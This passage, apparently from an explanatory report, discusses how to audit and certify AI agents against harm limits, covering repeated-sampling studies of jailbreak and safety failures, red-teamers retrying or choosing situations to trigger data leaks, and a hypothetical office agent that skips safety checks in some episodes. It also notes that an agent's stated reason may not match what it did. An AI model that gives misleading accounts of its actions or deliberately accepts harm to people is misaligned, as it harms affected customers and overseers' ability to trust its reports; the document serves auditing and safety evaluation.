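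| An episode exposes 1 record or fewer on average | Can still be true | Can still be true |
| At most one episode in a thousand has a leak | Can still be true | Doubtful |

The last entry follows from a short calculation. If the leak rate really is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak in ten random episodes is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

The one-in-ten agent has a 65% chance of producing this result, about 65 times the chance for an agent with a rate of one in a thousand. The result is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, but not against the average limit, because the one-in-ten agent meets that limit.

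A larger leak would also be evidence that the agent exceeds its average limit. Suppose the leak in the ten random episodes had exposed 1,000 records. The exact binomial method gives a lower bound of 0.5% on the leak rate, so if leaks are typically this large, the agent exposes at least 5 records per episode on average.

This reasoning holds only if the auditor chose the ten episodes at random and would also have reported a clean result. If 100 companies each check ten episodes of the one-in-a-thousand agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a leak. Anyone who hears only from that company will think the agent is far worse than it is. Transcripts from customer complaints and news stories are selected in the same way, since people rarely send in uneventful episodes. An auditor should treat these transcripts like a red-teamer's, even though nobody set out to find a leak.

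A single transcript can also undermine a certificate without showing that the average exceeds the limit. Suppose the developer argues that the database never releases more than 50 records per episode, so 149 clean transcripts are enough to show an average of at most 1 exposed record. If a red-teamer then produces a transcript with 1,000 exposed records, the assumed maximum of 50 is wrong. The average may still be below 1, but showing this would take at least 2,995 clean transcripts instead of the developer's 149.

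### Repeating the same request

A transcript records only one of the ways an agent might have responded to a situation. Several researchers have sent language models the same request many times to measure how much the responses vary.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received answers with different labels.

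Larsen found that testing each request once would misclassify about 7.5% of requests for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. A request counts as misclassified if the single answer's label differs from the majority label of the 20 answers. This standard is lenient for safety because if a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is "refusal", and a test that sees one refusal counts as correct. A single test can therefore miss rare failures more than 7.5% of the time.

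*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a collection of risky requests sorted by category. It first scored three answers per prompt, as a typical benchmark might, and then collected 100 per prompt, all at temperature 0.

| Model | Safety score from 3 answers | Failure rate over 100 answers | Harmful answers among the 100 |
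|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.978 | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.989 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

Broadwater concludes that a shallow test can hide large differences between models. The two models do differ, but some difference between the two evaluations besides the number of answers must have contributed to the gap between the score and the failure rate, because collecting more answers makes an average more precise without changing its expected value. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, which gives half marks when a model neither refuses clearly nor does harm, the labels from the 100 answers would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. The definition of failure also matters, since most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish.

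A larger study shows more clearly that repeating prompts can reveal many more that sometimes produce unsafe answers, even when the average rate of unsafe answers barely changes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. Qwen's share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

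An auditor who wants to estimate the average can therefore run many situations a few times each, but finding which situations are dangerous takes many runs of each. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, concluded that about three answers per prompt reveal most of the observable harm, but they never collected more than five. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, sampling five answers per prompt missed more than half of the prompts on which Qwen failed at least once in 150 answers.

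Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, to help choose which to retest. They trained it on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the five-answer run. Of the prompts in the top tenth of the ranking for Qwen, 40.8% failed at least once in the 150-answer run, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. A simpler rule, which picked the prompts closest in meaning to those that had already failed, did almost as well. This suggests that an auditor who finds one leak in the office agent should test similar requests next.

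The 40.8% applies to prompts that the program selected for being risky, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating such figures as population rates. A low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

Gemma 3n E4B failed 19.5% of the time in Broadwater's study and 0.63% in Broadwater and Broadwater's, on prompts from the same benchmark. The studies chose their prompts differently and used different settings. A failure rate reported without the prompt selection method and settings could be off by a factor of 30 for someone else's purposes.

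### Why the worst of 100 answers is not a rate

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 100 times without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. In their main test, with one answer per request, the model had given no harmful answers to these requests. With 100 answers per request, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

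*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a similar test with 313 requests and 10,000 answers to each. The table shows how the share of requests with at least one failure grew in these studies.

| Study | Model | With few answers per request | With many answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwater and Broadwater | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% (5 answers) | 27% (150 answers) |
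| Broadwater and Broadwater | Gemma 3n E4B | 1.5% (5 answers) | 5.1% (150 answers) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0% (1 answer) | 50% (100 answers) |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% (1 answer) | 74% (10,000 answers) |
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% (1 answer) | 18% (10,000 answers) |

These are shares of requests, and they say nothing definite about the chance that a particular answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues make this point about their own result. Many different patterns of failure would lead to a figure of 50% after 100 answers:

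| Pattern of failure | Requests with at least one failure in 100 answers | Share of all answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.7% chance per answer | about 50% | 0.7% |
| Half of the requests have a 5% chance per answer, the rest none | about 50% | 2.5% |
| Half of the requests always fail, the rest never do | 50% | 50% |

An average limit applies to the last column, where the values differ by a factor of about 70. To estimate these values, the auditor has to count every harmful answer instead of checking whether there was at least one.

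Searching many answers for the worst one also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one clean answer in a thousand has a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 clean answers, which is close to the 16.0% of Qwen's prompts that seemed to hide a failure. The actual judge's false alarm rate was probably lower, since only 3.8% of Gemma's prompts seemed to hide a failure. But when Broadwater and Broadwater compared the judge with a person on 200 answers, the two agreed only 80% of the time, so some of the hidden failures may not be real.

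The choice of judge strongly affected Nguyen and colleagues' result. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful gave a figure of 100% instead of 50%, partly because some answers were incoherent. One of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%.

### Right once and right every time

Most of these studies used small models, but larger ones are inconsistent too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The same five models did best throughout, but their scores depended on what counted as success:

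| What counts as success | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in a family | 100% |
| A correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants | 86% on average |

Much of the drop could come from repetition alone. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

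Kelly and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. They also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The result is still relevant to interpreting a high safety score. If an agent handles 97% of requests safely, a customer who sends four requests has about an 11% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

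### When someone can retry or choose the situation

An average limit works well when users make ordinary requests and accept whatever result they get, but less well when someone wants the harmful result and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for finding a leak in a sample. For an agent that leaks in one episode in a thousand, this probability is 1% after ten attempts, almost 10% after 100, and 63% after 1,000. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the agent would have to leak no more than about once in 100,000 episodes.

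The average limit holds throughout because the clean episodes offset the leak. But someone who wants the records can ignore the clean episodes and keep the leak, so the clean episodes only delay them.

Choosing the situation is more damaging because it changes the average itself. If the one-in-a-thousand agent leaks whenever it is asked to export a customer list, anyone who knows this can get 1,000 records with one request, even though the certificate still holds for the reference distribution.

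Resending a request helps only if the agent's behavior on that request varies between attempts. The coin agent leaks at random, so each attempt is a new chance of a leak. The trigger agent never leaks on a safe request, however many times it is sent. The same is true of the one-in-a-thousand agent if it leaks only on export requests. Repeating one randomly chosen ordinary request 1,000 times would then have a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, whereas sending 1,000 different randomly chosen requests would have a 63% chance. The formula is correct for repeats of a single request only if p is the chance of a leak on that request.

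Repeated attempts can cause a leak even when no one intends one. Software often retries failed tasks automatically, and if an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak on each run, a company that runs it 1,000 times a week has a 63% chance of at least one leak in any given week. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that developers report how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of interactions, instead of relying on how often a model refuses the first time.

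### From one transcript to an average

An auditor can use a red-teamer's transcript as evidence about the average across episodes only if they know how often the agent fails in that kind of situation and how often the situation arises. Suppose a red-teamer asks the office agent to export a customer list, and the agent sends 1,000 records to the wrong person. The auditor can proceed in five steps.

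1. *Preserve the settings.* The auditor saves the model version, instructions, tools, temperature, seed, mailbox contents and every reply from the outside world. The red-teamer should also record how many attempts came before the leak. Even with all of this, an exact repeat may be impossible. Larsen found that at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave word-for-word identical answers across all five seeds for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen thinks that small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers are the likely cause.

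2. *Rerun the episode.* The auditor repeats the same situation 100 times with new random choices. If 40 reruns leak, the leak was no fluke. If none do, the rate in this exact situation is probably below 3%, but the original leak still happened. The auditor should also have the judge grade some transcripts twice. Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 requests on which Qwen's five answers matched exactly.

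3. *Vary the situation.* The auditor changes the wording, the customer, the length of the list and the recipient, one at a time, to find out what sets off the leak. Small changes can matter a great deal. According to *Estimating Tail Risks*, ordinary rewording with no intent to trick the model can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The exact wording that the red-teamer used may therefore be much more dangerous, or much less, than the way customers usually ask.

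4. *Estimate the local rate.* This is the leak rate across the whole class of situations, here all export requests. The auditor draws real export requests from the company's files at random, because variants invented to cause leaks would inflate the rate. Suppose 60 of 200 such episodes leak, which gives a local rate of 30%.

5. *Weight it by how often the situation arises.* If export requests make up 0.2% of the agent's work, and each leak exposes 1,000 records, then:

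> contribution to the average = 0.002 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 0.6 records per episode

The agent can still meet its limit of 1 record if everything else it does adds no more than 0.4. In a department where export requests make up 1% of the work, the same leaks would add an average of 3 records per episode. That would refute, without further testing, the claim that the agent meets its limit on average there, because no other episodes can offset the excess.

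The frequency of the situation may be harder to estimate precisely than the local rate. With 60 leaks in 200 episodes, the local rate is probably between 24% and 37%, which puts the contribution between about 0.5 and 0.7 records. But if the 0.2% comes from finding 20 export requests among 10,000 in the files, the true share could be from 0.12% to 0.31%. That uncertainty alone would put the contribution between about 0.4 and 0.9 records.

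The weight also assumes that nobody makes export requests to cause a leak. For someone who does, the weight is 1 instead of 0.002, and the agent exposes an average of 300 records per episode. The auditor should report both averages, 0.6 records per episode for ordinary use and 300 for someone trying to cause a leak.

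## Judging a single harmful episode and who answers for it

Suppose the one-in-ten agent sends ten of a customer's records to a stranger, and the customer complains. The operator, the company that runs the agent, replies that the agent met its limit. Over the past year, the agent handled 10,000 episodes and exposed 9,900 records, an average of 0.99 per episode, which is below the limit of 1.

### What the operator's defence establishes

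If the counts are right, the operator has a good defense against the charge that it broke its promise about the average, but the case is close. With 10,000 episodes, the margin of error is about 0.06, so the agent's expected cost could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.05. The year's total was within the limit, but the policy's expected cost may be slightly over it.

The defence based on the average doesn't explain why this customer's records leaked. About 990 episodes leaked ten records each, and the average would be the same whichever customers they affected. The 9,010 clean episodes lowered the average but didn't protect this customer. The average also doesn't show whether the agent could have prevented the leak by checking the recipient.

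The customer may never have agreed to a limit that allows some leaks. A company that buys the agent can weigh the leaks against faster correspondence, but the people in its files are exposed by them and get little of the benefit.

### Four causes of the same leak

The agent may have picked fast mode at random, as its policy has it do in 10% of episodes. If so, it did what its developer trained it to do.

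The policy may instead give up safety in this kind of situation, as the cave rover's policy does when the sensor reads "rocky". If the agent skips the check whenever a customer asks for an export, the omission wasn't due to chance, and the agent will skip the check for the next customer who asks.

Noise in the environment may also have caused the leak. The agent may have worked carefully and still sent the file to the wrong address because the company directory listed an out-of-date one for the recipient.

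Finally, there may be a fault, meaning that the agent departed from the policy in the certificate. An update might have disabled the check, or someone might have set the probability of fast mode to 20%.

| Cause | Mode | Random draw | Version and settings | Who could have prevented the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended draw | Fast | Called for fast mode | As certified | Whoever chose the limit |
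| Sacrificed situation | Fast | Made no difference | As certified | Whoever chose the limit or the training situations |
| Noise | Careful | Called for careful mode | As certified | Whoever maintains the directory |
| Fault | Either | May not match the mode | May differ from the certificate | Whoever made or missed the error |

Some agents also track how much of their allowance is left. After nine clean episodes, such an agent has ten records to spare, so it may work fast. If it then leaks records, the leak is as much a part of the policy as one caused by a random draw, but it happened because the previous nine episodes were clean. An investigator can see this only if the operator recorded the remaining allowance at the start of the episode.

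Causes can overlap. If the agent worked fast and the directory was also wrong, a careful check would not have helped. An investigator can test this by rerunning the episode in careful mode with the recorded replies.

A permitted rate of leaks also makes faults harder to notice. Suppose a bug leaks ten records in an extra 0.5% of episodes, which raises the average from 1 to 1.05 records per episode. Detecting that change in the average would take about 14,000 episodes. If the agent should never leak, the first leak would be enough to start an investigation.

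### What to log beforehand

None of this evidence is easy to reconstruct after a complaint. For every episode, the operator needs to save whatever a rerun would require, such as the model version, the seed and the replies the agent received. It also needs to save:

- the number drawn, and the probability that the policy gave to each mode;
- the mode chosen and the remaining budget, if the agent tracks one;
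- each action the agent took.

A language model seldom has an explicit mode switch. Its randomness is spread over thousands of word choices, and Larsen found that the same settings don't always reproduce the same text. The operator should therefore save the text as well as the seed. An investigator can often infer the mode from the actions, for example by checking whether the agent searched the directory before sending the email. The agent's explanation of why it skipped the search is weaker evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on what it did.

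The log has to cover clean episodes too, because without them nobody can tell whether the agent skips the check in 10% of episodes or in 60%. But a complete log is a second copy of the customers' records, so the operator needs to restrict access to it and delete the sensitive parts once the period for complaints is over.

### Making the agent's coin toss verifiable

The operator usually controls the log and has a motive to describe a fault as an intended draw. It could record afterwards that the random number selected fast mode. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for automated decisions in general, including lotteries. Publishing the program's code doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders still can't tell which random number the program used, or whether someone ran it several times and kept the result they liked.

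Their remedy relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes a secret value without revealing it. When the owner later discloses the secret, anyone can check that it matches the string. Such a scheme could work as follows for the office agent.

1. The operator chooses a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, together with a commitment to the policy and its 10% rule.
2. A public draw that the operator can't control, such as a dice roll before witnesses, produces a second number.
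3. Each request gets an episode number on arrival. A fixed formula combines the two numbers with the episode number to give a value between 0 and 1, and the agent works fast if the value is below 0.1.
4. After a complaint, the operator discloses the value for that episode and proves that it came from the formula.

Without the commitment, the operator could invent a convenient secret after the leak. Without the public draw, it could try out secrets in advance to find one that protected its favourite customers. A random secret spares all of 20 particular episodes 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the operator would need about eight attempts on average to find one that did. If the operator could number the requests after seeing the values, it could give the fast episodes to customers who are unlikely to complain.

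Disclosing the secret would let anyone predict which future episodes will be fast. Kroll and colleagues therefore also use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let the operator prove that a value follows from the committed secret without revealing it. Such a proof is practical for a single explicit draw, but proving that a large language model chose every word as its policy prescribes would take far more computation.

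A verified draw shows that the leak followed the announced rule, but the rule itself may be bad. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that randomisation and constraints set in advance can't guarantee that a system is free of bias, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. For example, suppose fast mode sends files to the wrong person mainly when two people in the address book share a surname. A fair 10% draw would then expose customers with common surnames far more often than others.

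### Whether a chosen rate of harm is worse than an accident

Two operators might each run an agent that leaks ten records in 10% of episodes. One agent leaks them because its policy calls for fast mode, while the other always works carefully but has a directory full of errors. The customers suffer equally, but many people would still blame the first operator more.

One reason is foreseeability. The first operator can't know which customer will suffer, but it knows that some will, because with 200 episodes a week, the chance of a week without a leak is less than one in a billion. But the second operator will know this too once it has counted a month's leaks, and if it carries on, it has also chosen the rate.

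Whether a safer action was available separates the two cases better. In every fast episode, the first agent could have worked carefully instead. The second operator may have had no better directory to use, but if it could have corrected the directory in an afternoon and didn't, it is hard to see why it deserves less blame.

The main argument for leniency is that every useful activity imposes some risk. A delivery company with a thousand vans knows that some of them will hit people, and a city that raises a speed limit accepts more deaths to shorten journeys. Few people would call either a murderer. If quantifying a harm made developers more blameworthy for it, they would also have a reason not to measure it.

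A van driver, though, tries to avoid a collision on every trip, and the remaining risk is what that effort fails to prevent. The one-in-ten agent makes no such effort in fast mode. It is more like a delivery company that tells its drivers to ignore their mirrors on every tenth trip. Defenders could answer that the company also skips a precaution when it doesn't buy the most expensive brakes, and that nobody objects if the brakes would cost far more than the accidents they prevent.

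Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much the safer action costs and how much harm it prevents. Training provides a figure for this comparison. In the running example, careful and fast mode score equally when the penalty is 0.4 reward points per exposed record. If a reward point is worth €10 to the company, the policy treats each exposed record as €4 of harm. If each exposure actually costs the customer €50, the company gains €40 from a fast episode and causes €500 of harm. If it costs the customer €1, careful work would cost €40 to prevent €10 of harm, and the complaint is much weaker.

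The developer chose a limit of 1 record per episode, and the €4 price followed from that limit, even if nobody at the company chose the price itself. An operator that defends itself by pointing to the limit therefore still has to justify the price. Choosing a rate of harm doesn't make the rate worse, but it rules out the excuse of ignorance and may leave evidence of how little the operator thought a record was worth.

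### What an average counts for in law

A customer who sues for *negligence* has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care. In the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula, under which a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For a fast episode with €50 of harm per record, the burden is €40 and the expected harm is €500, so the operator loses. At €1 per record, the expected harm is less than the burden, so the customer gets nothing.

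The agent's average matters to this test because it is evidence of how likely harm is. Meeting the limit counts for little if the operator set it. Meeting a regulator's limit would count for more, although courts don't usually treat compliance as conclusive.

Under *strict liability*, the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. The average is then no defence, but the operator can use it to estimate how much compensation it will owe. At €50 per record, the one-in-ten agent would cost an average of €50 per episode in compensation and earn only €4 more than an agent that always works carefully, so the operator would have a financial reason to switch to the careful agent.

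Product liability is usually a claim against the developer rather than the operator. The customer has to prove that the product was defective, which can be easier for a fault than for an intended draw because a fault departs from the design. If the harm came from an intended draw, the customer has to prove that the design itself was defective. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, and an agent that always works carefully is an obvious candidate.

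The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024, treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products. A claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses, so the outcome may depend on an operator's or developer's logs.

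The directive might not help the customer in the office example, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count as damage under it. A claim under the EU's data protection law would be more natural. The directive matters more for agents that can injure people or damage their property.

Under EU product law, statistics about a group of products can count against their developer. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of devices had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty.

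Penalties for each incident also work differently. The table compares two fines over 10,000 episodes. One is a flat €100 for each episode with a leak, and the other is €10 for each exposed record.

| Agent | Episodes with a leak | Total at €100 per episode | Total at €10 per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10,000 | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
| One-in-ten | 1,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| One-in-a-thousand | 10 | €1,000 | €100,000 |

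A flat fine strongly favours the agent with the largest leaks. A fine per record treats all three agents alike, just as the average limit does. To discourage large leaks in particular, a regulator needs a fine that rises faster than the number of records. A good average doesn't cancel the fine in any of these schemes, though an authority might take it into account when setting the amount.

### Waymo and the school buses

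An automated driving system can have good aggregate figures and still commit individual violations. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to company figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October.

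NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists just one incident, which did not involve a crash. The regulator concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. This inference was sound, since cars that share software tend to share its weaknesses, and a fleet that drives so far will meet the same situation many times.

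By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall soon afterwards. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that, in the same statement, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

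Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove it on to clear the road.

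Of the four causes, this was a fault, since nobody intended it, but it resembled a sacrificed situation because it arose from the software's priorities and recurred in one kind of encounter. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo put the share with the defect at 100%, though most had presumably never passed a school bus illegally.

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, which is one citation per 1.5 million miles. That rate is a poor measure of how the cars behave around stopped school buses, because most miles don't include one. If the cars met one every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), there would have been 1,800 encounters and one citation for every 150. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus,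 which is the number needed to calculate the actual rate.

The same request shows what an investigator needs from a log. NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, the time the car requested remote help, and video from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after. It also asked for the car's planned path, its predictions about other road users, and a short explanation of its decision. A company that fails to answer faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

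California's own logging rule would have been less useful. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a car's recorder to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and requires the data to remain available for three years. The recalled behaviour caused no collisions, so this rule alone would not have preserved any record of it. A logging duty that depends on harm misses episodes in which the agent behaved badly but happened to cause no harm.

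Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and said they now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

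Remote assistance's wrong answer was a fault in Waymo's service, which includes remote assistance, but someone assessing only the software would treat it as noise in the environment. A parent at the bus stop has no reason to care about this distinction, but the engineers who have to prevent the next incident do. They can draw it only because the question and answer were recorded.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. A comparison with human drivers would make the Waymo car look ordinary, although Texas law forbids all drivers from doing this. Waymo's safety board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Such comparisons help to judge whether replacing human drivers makes the roads safer, but a police officer wouldn't accept them as an excuse from a human driver.

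In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked in 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the incidents may have happened before March, and police don't cite every violation.

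### California's notices of noncompliance

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, but a driverless car doesn't have one. In 2024, California's legislature considered holding manufacturers liable for each traffic violation through the traffic courts. The Judicial Council of California objected in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024) that this solution was "not operationally viable".

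California instead lets an officer who sees an apparent violation issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code. The notice gives the alleged offence, the time and place, and the licence plate, and the manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

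The section sets no fine and states that a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The manufacturer can dispute what happened. This is a sensible way to treat a single bad episode because the event goes on record and the regulator can look for a pattern before drawing conclusions about the whole fleet.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the department's stronger powers, which include limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The department can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the regulations don't define the term.

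Manufacturers of self-driving cars have to certify that they have designed the system to comply with all the traffic laws that apply to its driving, except where safety requires otherwise. The certification doesn't include a permitted rate of violations. Because it describes the design, one violation doesn't prove it false. But a manufacturer that had trained its cars to break the law in a chosen share of trips could hardly sign it truthfully.

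On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction zone and that another had tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions. The DMV still called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", because cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

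*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. Its taxis can still use ordinary streets in California. To return to the freeways, the company has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which a low crash rate across all its driving can't establish.

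## Enforcing a limit in every episode

A developer who needs every episode to stay within a limit can have the agent track how much of the limit it has used, tighten the limit as the episode goes on, or check each action before it takes effect. If none of these can rule out harm, the developer can accept a small, stated probability of exceeding the limit.

Some research papers use "every episode" in a weaker sense. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, develop a learning method that satisfies its constraints in every episode with high probability. However, the constraints apply to the expected cost of the policy selected for an episode, and the episode itself may cost more. The method needs a baseline policy that complies with room to spare. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between this baseline and a candidate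 policy that may break the limit. It follows the baseline with probability:

> (candidate's cost − limit) / (candidate's cost − baseline's cost)

The costs here are upper bounds on expected costs. With careful mode as the baseline, fast mode as the candidate and a limit of 1 record, the probability of using careful mode is (10 − 1) / (10 − 0) = 0.9. This gives the one-in-ten agent, which would meet this "every episode" guarantee while leaking ten records in a tenth of its episodes.

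### A running budget

An agent can't stay within a budget reliably if it doesn't know how much it has spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget to what the agent observes. An episode starts with a budget equal to the limit, and each action reduces it:

> new budget = old budget − cost of the action

The agent earns its usual reward until its total cost for the episode exceeds the limit. After that, it receives a large penalty at every step. Since costs can't be negative, the total can't fall back below the limit, so an agent that always avoids the penalty keeps every episode within the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can train the agent because the limit is now part of the reward.

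Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. Real training uses a finite penalty, so exceeding the budget can again be worthwhile if it earns enough reward. If the penalty adds up to 200 reward points, an action that exceeds the budget in one episode out of a thousand loses 0.2 points on average, so the agent does best to take it whenever it gains more than that. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, raising the penalty setting from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but settings of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, probably because of numerical problems in training.

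The agent needs to see its budget. Without that information, the agent in the same pendulum experiment left much of its budget unused and did worse at its task. Agents with an average limit put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others.

Sootla and colleagues describe several of their policies as safe with probability 1 because no test run exceeded the budget. They tested each policy on 100 runs, and by the rule of three, seeing no violations in 100 runs is consistent with exceeding the budget in up to 3% of episodes. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

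McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, forbid actions that could exceed the budget instead of penalizing them. Before each step, their method works out which actions fit within the remaining budget even at their highest possible cost, and the agent may choose only from these. The limit applies at every moment, not just at the end. This matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because a car that runs out of fuel halfway can't reach a later filling station.

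When a limit must hold in every episode, the best policy never needs to choose actions at random. If a policy chooses randomly between two allowed actions, always taking the better one earns at least as much and stays within the limit. The same change would break an average limit, since an agent that always works fast exposes ten records per episode.

An action that stays within the remaining budget may still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the office agent has ten emails to handle and a budget of 1 exposed record. It exposes one record while handling the third email, and the seventh will expose another whatever the agent does. This can't happen if the agent can always choose an action that exposes nothing, such as holding the email for a person to review. Without such an action, the agent has to plan ahead.

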